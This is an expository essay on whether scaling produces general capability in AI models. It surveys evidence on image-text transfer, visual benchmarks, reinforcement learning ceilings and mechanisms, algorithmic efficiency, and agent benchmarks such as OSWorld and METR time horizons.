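Kimi K2.5 has the strongest reported gain in text performance from training on images. Its scores on three text-only tests rose after a later stage of training, which used reinforcement learning on tasks that required looking at pictures.

| Test | Before | After |
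|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 |

The gain on GPQA Diamond could be luck, because the benchmark has only 198 questions and the gain amounts to about four more correct answers. The gain on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, is unlikely to be luck. But the visual tasks included mathematics and science problems, and practice in solving those could help with exam questions whether or not the problems had pictures. Moonshot suggests that the model became more certain on questions that resemble visual tasks, such as counting. *Kimi K2.5* does not include a comparison with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on text-only problems, which would show how much the pictures contributed.

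The same report has better evidence for transfer from text to images. Before the reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on text-only examples of handling images by writing short programs. This was enough to get the model to use tools on real pictures, for tasks such as counting objects and locating them. In early trials, adding examples with pictures gave much worse results, possibly because good ones were scarce. Pretraining had already linked text to images, so the result shows that a model can apply a method learned in text to pictures it can already interpret.

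*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Tsinghua, also compares a model that takes images with its text-only base model, GLM-5-Turbo. The new model kept the base model's programming ability and beat it on three tests. It also had extra training on programming, so the images may not explain these results. The team does show that adding images need not damage text ability, but warns that skills left out of reinforcement learning sometimes declined, especially those least like the tasks in training.

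These results favour the view that images mainly add a skill. Training on text clearly improves visual performance, which is transfer and some evidence for general capability. In the controlled studies, training on images usually has almost no effect on text performance or slightly reduces it, though the models are much smaller than ERNIE 5.0 or Kimi K2.5. Under Aghajanyan's law, images could still help text at a larger scale. Testing this would mean training a trillion-parameter model twice, with and without images, and neither Baidu nor Moonshot reports having done so.

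### Rare concepts and elementary visual tests

Even as a separate skill, vision has been uneven. Udandarao and colleagues (2024) counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in the training data of earlier image models, and compared the counts with the models' performance on each concept. Each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by a constant factor. If going from 100 pictures of a rare bird to 1,000 raised accuracy by ten points, the next ten points would take 10,000 pictures. By Chollet's standard, needing so many examples counts against general capability. Those models were much smaller than today's, and most had no large language model attached, so the exact relationship may no longer hold.

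Tests that need little knowledge reveal a different weakness, and Baidu's February 2026 comparison includes two of them. VLMs Are Blind tests whether models can, for example, count how many times two lines cross or tell whether two circles overlap. In 2024, leading models averaged below 60% on its questions, which people find trivial. VisuLogic consists of visual puzzles, such as choosing the figure that continues a pattern, that are designed to be hard to solve from a description in words.

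| Model | VLMs Are Blind | VisuLogic |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | 91.4 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.8 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.1 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 29.8 |

VisuLogic questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and people score only about 51%. ERNIE 5.0 had almost overcome the problem that led researchers to call such models blind, but it was barely better than guessing at visual puzzles. Targeted training may have contributed to its high score on the first problem, since drawings of lines and circles are easy to generate by the million, though Baidu does not say so. Either way, the ability did not carry over to the puzzles. Later training didn't help much with them, since the pretrained version had already scored 28.5 on VisuLogic.

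Moonshot's comparison from the same month includes BabyVision, a set of basic visual tasks on which adults score about 94%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, Kimi K2.5 36.5%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. These models were already strong at mathematics. Kimi K2.5 scored 95.4% on the HMMT contest, so a general inability to reason can't explain its low BabyVision score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, Kimi K2.5 correctly answered 31.5% of the text-only questions and 21.3% of those with images, although the two sets may differ in difficulty.

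One reason for such failures is that a model can often guess an answer from the wording of a question. Liew and colleagues found that small pretrained models sometimes answered "yes" to every question, or "no" to every question. They therefore changed the test format and compared scores with and without the picture to isolate how much the picture helped. Moonshot noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes ignored images after text-only fine-tuning. To correct this, it used tasks that could not be solved without the image. Han and colleagues call this tendency "vision laziness" and found that it arises when images enter training late, because the model has already learned to rely on language.

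Another reason is that detail can be lost before the model processes the picture. *ResVision* (November 2026) tested a different way of resizing pictures for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, which raised its average on five visual benchmarks by 5.3 points without any change to the model. In a separate test where the model could use tools to examine the picture, combining the resizing with a method for inspecting parts of the picture in context raised the average from 75.6 to 82.0. Some apparent failures of visual reasoning are therefore caused by the input, and developers can fix them without a larger model or more training data.

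## What reinforcement learning, thinking time and better methods add

Most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining, largely from training models to reason in writing before they answer. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text. Given a maths question, it may work out the answer, guess, or add a second question as if it were writing a worksheet. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the kinds of attempt that succeed.

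### One round of training

Suppose the model makes five attempts to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. In the first, it writes that the remainders for successive powers of 7 cycle through 2, 4, 3 and 1, notes that 100 is a multiple of four, and answers 1. In the second, it finds the same cycle but miscounts and answers 2. In the other three, it guesses 2, 3 and 4 without any working. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the first attempt a score of 1 and the rest 0.

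A widely used algorithm called GRPO then compares each attempt with the group. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula, leaving out a tiny constant:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Here the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the first attempt has an advantage of 2 and each of the others has −0.5. Training adjusts the parameters to make every token of the first attempt more probable and the tokens of the others less probable. This method is crude because it penalises the second attempt as much as a guess, although most of that attempt's reasoning was sound, and it would have rewarded a lucky guess. But over thousands of questions, careful working succeeds more often than guessing, so it becomes more common.

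If all five attempts were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning therefore needs questions that the model already solves some of the time. Khatri and colleagues used 16 attempts per question and permanently dropped a question once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

A model can learn to reason at greater length without being shown examples of longer reasoning. Siyu Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model without such examples. Its answers to problems from the AIME contest grew from an average of 3,248 tokens to 6,504, and it wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3. Thinking time is the computation a model uses while answering. Each extra token takes another pass through the network, and the model can build on intermediate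 results it has already written down.

### GPT-4.5 against a smaller model that reasons

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. It had scaled up pretraining but had not trained the model to reason at length. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the model with the older GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a reasoning model that is presumably much smaller, though OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

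| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |

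GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, including mathematics, so the larger pretraining run brought broad gains. OpenAI's Mark Chen said the gains matched the company's forecast for another tenfold step in scale, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*. But o3-mini scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 on contest mathematics.

GPT-4.5, the larger model, still did better on factual recall, as the experiments on stored facts would predict. It also did far better on freelance programming, even though o3-mini was much better at fixing software. Training a model to reason therefore helped with a narrower range of tasks than the mathematics score suggests. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had also improved GPT-4.5's architecture and training methods.

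OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, so they could triple the later training while barely increasing the total. Epoch AI estimated that training a model to reason let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a reasoning model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training would match a non-reasoning model with $200 million and $2 million. The estimate rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

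Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-5 encouraged headlines declaring scaling dead. Epoch AI instead expected larger training runs to return. Once the later stages of training take up a large share of the budget, tripling spending on them nearly triples the total cost, so further gains are no longer cheap.

Larger models returned in 2026. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* places Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model codenamed Spud in a new class of larger models. R&D World reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said better pretraining makes all the later steps easier, because the model starts out more capable and needs to make fewer mistakes as it learns. In OpenAI's published losses, GPT-5.5 was only about level with GPT-4.5, as thezvi notes, but GPT-6.2 was far ahead of both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training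 is (still) not plateauing*, takes these figures as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued.

The newer models also had more reinforcement learning and better methods, so we can't tell from their scores how much the larger pretraining runs contributed. The scores do show that pretraining could achieve more than it had with GPT-4.5.

### The ceiling on gains from reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) measuring how scores rise with reinforcement learning. An S-shaped curve fitted their results:

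R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after training with compute C. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 21%, its ceiling is 61%, and B is 2. It reaches 41% when C equals M, 53% at twice that compute, 59% at four times and 60% at eight times. The last doubling uses as much compute as all the training before it and adds less than two percentage points.

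The best recipe in their comparison, applied to a model with 8 billion parameters, had an estimated ceiling of 61%, well below the 100% limit on any percentage. When the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, it closely predicted the next 50,000.

Developers can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Increasing the response limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early gains but also led to a higher ceiling. The larger Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. However, the two models differed in more than size.

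In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to isolate the effect of pretraining. They pretrained networks with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single correct solution. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, with a near-perfect rank correlation (0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value). Models pretrained on more games also improved faster.

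The best share of the total budget for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew, from about 20% for a network with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Most of the budget still went to pretraining. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematics, showed a similar link between pretraining and later gains. If this link holds for frontier models, pretraining and reinforcement learning complement each other.

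Forecasts are less reliable outside the subject that a model practises. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training, the S-shape and a straight line that adds a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. The two were almost identical over that range. When training continued to step 350, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well but programming and planning scores unreliably.

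### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. When they allowed enough attempts at each problem, the original models caught up with their trained versions and sometimes solved more problems. Even a model that solves a problem only once in 200 attempts on average has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024.

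Cheng and colleagues usually found the same pattern in mathematics, but not on every task. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that much longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve.

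Counting only final answers can overstate the original model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues found that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change how the original model compares with the one trained by reinforcement learning.

Siyu Zhang and colleagues looked for the tokens that explain how reinforcement learning changed their model's results. They ran the original and trained models side by side on 120 AIME problems. The original model wrote the solution, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed.

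| Who wrote the solution | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Original model, with the trained model's choice at about 4% of tokens | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The original model therefore already had most of the ability to carry out a solution, but it still depended on the trained model's choices at the points where the two disagreed. When the team kept the opening word but used the original model's most probable token at the later disagreements, the original model solved only 14.7% of the problems. Inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule did not reproduce the benefit either. The trained model had learned which choices to make, and this added about nine points.

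Shen and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning in chess depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves the network already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the network's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Even those rare correct moves were not wholly new, because the network could already have played them occasionally.

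*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving smaller ones and combining them. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It would complete all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, so a test with 1,024 attempts would probably miss the ability. At 95% per step, it would succeed more than a third of the time. The same results could be described as a new ability or as an old one made reliable.

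Cheng and colleagues looked at the methods models use as well as their success rates. They compared 16 solutions from the original model with 16 from the trained model on each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, but 12.7% of its solutions used a method absent from the original model's 16. On one programming question, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually used a faster search. Sixteen samples are too few to prove that the original model could never have used these new methods. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that changing how often a network uses its existing methods can by itself widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

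Factual recall provides clearer evidence that reinforcement learning draws out knowledge a model already has. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Renfei Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on questions about obscure facts that it could not answer. They then tested it on different, much more common facts that it had also failed to recall. Its score rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with about 1% after ordinary training on the same examples. The training examples did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have stored them during pretraining. Most of the gain depended on the model repeatedly making fresh attempts as it improved.

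Some pretrained models can even work as agents. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, gave several of them the first few steps of another agent's work on software problems and let them continue. The best solved 39% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 62% in eight. But pretraining can now include more than ordinary text. The score of the team's own model rose from 10% to 27% during a stage that added longer documents and data resembling records of agents at work. When reinforcement learning seems to draw out an ability, the model may already have it because developers put examples of it into pretraining.

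On balance, these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly selects and combines abilities learned in pretraining and makes them more reliable. They involve small models and short training runs, so they are weaker evidence about frontier models. Whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or makes an existing one reliable matters less to users than to theorists, because an ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the successful attempt.

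For general capability, it matters more whether training in one subject improves performance in others. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. Training in one subject therefore does not reliably improve reasoning in general.

### Progress from better methods

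Developers also improve their pretraining methods, and several studies have tried to measure how much compute this saves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the best public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. Better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better models and training procedures cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The better data came partly from broader collection and partly from improved filtering and extraction.

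This is well below Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about threefold a year. One likely reason is that Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a tiny amount by current standards, and some methods help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments and published results explained less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. Khatri and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning, where some methods that looked better in short runs had lower performance limits.

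Progress therefore cannot be divided into a fixed share from scale and the rest from method. A researcher with little compute would have seen only a modest benefit from the transformer, and a company that had kept the LSTM would have gained much less from its extra chips. Finding better methods also takes compute. Epoch AI notes that, including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

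Large savings in compute are still possible. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model developer Magic, reports matching the pretraining loss of DeepSeek V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. The reported saving was 48-fold on program code and 127-fold on solutions to mathematics problems. Models with equal loss may still differ in ability.

The price of using models has fallen even faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. This drop may reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between companies as well as better algorithms. The estimate also covers scores that some model has already reached, so it is of little use for judging the cost of reaching a new one. But it does mean that an ability that first appears in a very large, expensive model may later be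 available in cheaper ones.

### What remains of "scale alone"

This evidence gives little support to the view that adding parameters alone produces general capability. Larger base models can reach higher performance through reinforcement learning, but o3-mini beat OpenAI's largest model at mathematics, science and fixing software.

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test at the frontier of whether scaling a fixed method is enough to produce general capability. Its gains were broad and roughly as large as OpenAI had forecast, so the old method still worked, but it was a much less efficient way to improve reasoning than training a smaller model to think before answering. With reinforcement learning, if developers keep the base model and recipe the same, more compute only brings the score closer to a ceiling. Both results make a fixed method an unlikely route to general intelligence in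 practice, though they don't prove it is impossible.

The open-method reading fits the evidence best. Reinforcement learning is a general way to turn compute into ability, and it works better on models with stronger pretraining. But it needs tasks with a reliable way to grade the attempts, and Epoch AI lists a shortage of such tasks among the things that could slow further scaling. If experts have to build new tasks for every field, much of the resulting ability will come from their work on individual tasks, a source that the open-method reading was supposed to exclude.

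## Agents in virtual worlds and on computers

Some trillion-parameter models now take actions as well as answer questions. Wu Dao 2.0's developers made an early attempt to present their model this way in June 2021, when they launched it at a forum in Beijing and introduced Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" based on the model.

### Hua Zhibing, the virtual student

Global Times reported that Hua debuted in a video of its music, poetry and paintings. Tsinghua University enrolled it in the computer science department. According to the university's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, Hua can compose music, reason, react to emotions, answer questions and write code. In Shanghai Daily's *Meet China's 1st AI university student*, project leader Jie Tang put it at the level of a primary school pupil. Tang also thought it might reach the cognitive level of a 12-year-old within a year,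 according to Sixth Tone's *China's Newest Computer Science Student Is a Computer*. The academy's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, told the forum that combining a large model with immense computing power was a plausible route to artificial general intelligence.

Some of these abilities may only have been planned. Shanghai Daily's article lists writing code among the skills Hua was expected to have by graduation. In Tao (2021), *Virtual idols walk out of the virtual world*, Tang hopes Hua will master basic skills before seeking breakthroughs in reasoning and emotional interaction.

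It is also unclear how much of the video came from Wu Dao. It shows a young woman walking around the campus while a voice introduces her. According to Global Times, Tang said she was a real person whose face and voice the developers had synthesised. Shanghai Daily's *China's virtual student enrolls at Tsinghua* attributes the appearance, voice, music and paintings to Wu Dao 2.0, but Technology Times credits the appearance, voice and music to Xiaoice, a chatbot company that had split off from Microsoft. The second account seems more likely, since Chen (2021) reports that developers had also used Xiaoice's technology to make virtual idols and news anchors. If so, Wu Dao may have supplied only the poetry, the paintings and some ability to converse. A computer science student at Tsinghua told Sixth Tone that Hua combined functions that several parties had built separately, and was "not really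 a milestone".

The video is weak evidence of general capability, even if a model produced everything except the actor. The developers could choose the best poem and painting, and viewers did not see Hua respond to anything. The developers also do not seem to have published a test that supports the comparisons with schoolchildren. A real test of a virtual student would be to give it an assignment, let it use the library and a computer, return its work with corrections and see what it did next.

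### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to add up last month's invoices in a spreadsheet. Software around the model sends it the request and a screenshot. The model chooses an action, such as opening a folder, and the software carries it out and sends back a new screenshot. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or steps. In its definition of agents, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, Anthropic stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step to judge its progress.

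An agent's actions determine what it sees next, whereas an exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it and is unaffected by earlier wrong answers. An agent asked to total last month's invoices may open the wrong folder and add up the wrong ones without noticing. It also has to remember after 80 steps that only last month's invoices count, and it may have to deal with a pop-up window that the user didn't mention.

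Errors also compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong permanently, and its chance of finishing rises to about 90%. Repairing mistakes can therefore help as much as avoiding them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, attributes the increase in the length of tasks agents can finish mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

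### From Gato to SIMA 2

Simulated worlds let researchers run this loop thousands of times without breaking anything. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers converted everything into tokens, including button presses and the positions of the robot's joints, and trained the network to predict the next action in recordings of experts, most of them other AI systems. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

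Gato had only 1.2 billion parameters, partly because it had to respond fast enough to control a robot. Larger versions did better than smaller ones after the same amount of training. But nearly all of these tasks were in its training data, so its wide range of scores is weak evidence of how it would do on new tasks. DeepMind also tested it on four tasks held back from training, giving it a limited number of demonstrations of each. Earlier training usually helped, but not with the Atari game Boxing, even though Gato had been trained on many other Atari games. If general capability is judged by transfer to new tasks, the Boxing result counts against it.

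SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, starts from a version of Google's Gemini model already trained on text and images. It sees only what a player would see on the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. The team trained it on recordings of people playing, with descriptions of what they were doing, and then used reinforcement learning. In the games used for training, SIMA 2 completed about 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for its predecessor and over 70% for people.

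DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 on two environments it had not trained on: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and MineDojo, a set of tasks in Minecraft. It beat its predecessor by roughly 13 percentage points, but both this gain and its success rate were much lower than in the games it had trained on. So some of its skill transfers to new games, but much of it depends on practice in particular ones. SIMA 2 then practised in ASKA on tasks that Gemini proposed and scored, and it improved without more human demonstrations. This is evidence that an agent can learn in a new environment, though the agent relied on a second model to judge its success. DeepMind also reported that SIMA 2 struggled with very long tasks and remembered only its recent interactions.

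The comparison with its predecessor cannot show how much model size helps, because the training method changed too. Studies that vary only size and data cover less but isolate the effect of scale better. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls et al., 2023) trained networks of many sizes to copy a program that plays NetHack, a complex dungeon game. As compute grew, the networks' errors in predicting the program's moves fell along a power law, and their game scores rose accordingly. Larger agents planned from this trend scored about 1.5 times as high as the best earlier agents of their kind. However, even a perfect imitator would play only as well as the program it copied.

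In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024), Pearce and colleagues at Microsoft trained networks on recordings of people playing the combat game Bleeding Edge. Some networks predicted the player's next action, and others, called world models, predicted the next image on the screen. Loss fell predictably with more compute in both cases, but the best way to divide extra compute between parameters and data differed. For a tenfold increase in compute, a world model that divided each image into 256 tokens should have about 3.1 times as many parameters, while one that used 540 tokens should have 4.2 times as many. A network that predicted actions from 540 tokens should have only about twice as many parameters and nearly five times the data.

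The weak scaling hypothesis therefore seems to hold for actions and virtual worlds as well as for text. Only the NetHack study links lower loss to better play, and it covers just one game.

### Using a computer

OSWorld (Xie and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 369 tasks on a real operating system, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A program checks the final state of the computer, so an agent can't pass by describing what it would do. When the test came out, the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a corrected version of the test, about the same as the human score.

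AI agents were at first much worse at computer use than at programming. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the tasks that agents could complete by looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than those they could complete in software and reasoning, though the length of both was growing at a similar rate. An agent with a general ability to act would not show such a large gap, since most of the computer tasks were easy for people. Agents have been catching up at computer use since then, which could reflect either growing generality or more training on this type of task.

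A high OSWorld score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at reading screens. Epoch AI's 2025 review of the test found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands alone, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with short programs. A person might take the same shortcuts, but editing a file with a program is a different skill from finding your way around unfamiliar software. The review also found that about a tenth of the tasks had serious errors and that most needed fewer than ten steps.

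### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures the length of software and research tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. It runs each model about eight times per task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80% success. On a task that takes people two hours, an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish in ten minutes or work for much longer than two hours.

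The 50% horizons below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), except Mythos Preview's, which comes from *Misplaced panic over AI progress* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
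| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours |

METR's 2025 paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The recent rate is hard to estimate because METR has few tasks long enough that the best models fail them. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's horizon is exactly three hours, the low end would mean a doubling time of eight months between the two models, and the high end about six weeks.

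Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents may fail at a roughly constant rate per unit of human task time. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of 14 minutes. A 50% success rate is useful for writing a program that a test can check, because the user can discard a failure and try again, but not for handling a payment or a medical record.

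METR's November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results would be expected if training improves performance far more on tasks whose answers a program can check, where reinforcement learning works best, than on other tasks.

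Success rates on real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

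In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam takes such data as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do, and argues that the gap is growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

Part of the gap may arise because METR's human times mostly come from people new to the code. In its 2025 paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours could therefore take an employee one to three hours, which is close to the length at which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time. That would explain the difference in level, but not the slower growth that Naam describes.

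It also does not explain the results of *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although two of them lead its index of general benchmarks.

### What the model does and what the tools do

Alibaba says its Qwen3.8-Max model carried out a software project on its own over 16 days in internal testing, according to A News. The model built a framework that used feedback, tests and logs to improve itself.

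The 16 days measure how long the machine ran, while METR's hours measure how long skilled people need for a task, so the two are not comparable. A slower model, or one that waited a week for tests to finish, would run longer without doing anything harder. To allow a comparison, Alibaba would have to say how long skilled programmers would need for the same project. It would also help to know how many runs failed and whether anyone outside the company has used the result. The account does suggest that an agent can work on a project for a long time without stopping or completely losing track of it, which models of 2024 could rarely do for an hour.

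Qwen3.8-Max must have relied on other software to do this, because it can take in at most a million tokens at once. If it had written 30 tokens a second throughout, it would have produced about 41 million, and even a tenth of that would exceed its limit. The other software, which developers call a harness, must have stored notes, files or summaries and supplied them when needed. A harness may also run the model's code, retry failed steps, or keep the model working until the tests pass.

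Marcus argues that harnesses, code interpreters and automatic checking probably account for much of the recent progress, and that better agent scores are therefore not evidence for scaling models. This argument counts against the fixed-method reading of "scale alone" more than the open-method one, because a harness that helps with every kind of program is a general way to turn computation into results.

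On METR's tasks, a better model seems to matter more than a more elaborate harness. METR ran most of the earlier models in one common harness, with only small changes for o1, so different tools can't explain most of the early growth in horizons. In February 2026 it also compared its own fairly simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the polished programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and neither product did significantly better. These results may not hold for a project that lasts 16 days, where storing and retrieving information matters much more.

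In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how 14 models would score on four agent benchmarks from the models' answers to ordinary test questions, which involve no actions. They picked the questions whose results best tracked the agent scores, fitted a formula to 13 models, and used it to predict the scores of the one left out. With about 100 questions, the average error was under four percentage points, and the method ranked pairs of models correctly about 85% of the time. It cost less than a hundredth as much as running the agents.

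If the differences between agents came mainly from special skill with tools, short questions should not predict them so well. The result weakens the claim that agent tests measure a separate ability, at least on tasks of this length. But strong models tend to be better at most things, so some correlation is almost guaranteed, and the sample is only 14 models. The method could also fail for a model with unusual training, which is where a separate test would be most useful.

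No one can divide the credit for an agent's performance into fixed shares for the model and its harness. A code interpreter does nothing until a model writes code for it, and GPT-4 with a code interpreter still had a time horizon of only minutes. Without a code interpreter, Claude Opus 4.6 could not test its own work. An agent's score therefore describes the model and harness together, and if a company reports only its best combination, readers cannot tell which of the two improved.

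### Thousands of agents on one problem

Developers can also scale the number of agents. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, a total of about 100 years of agent time.

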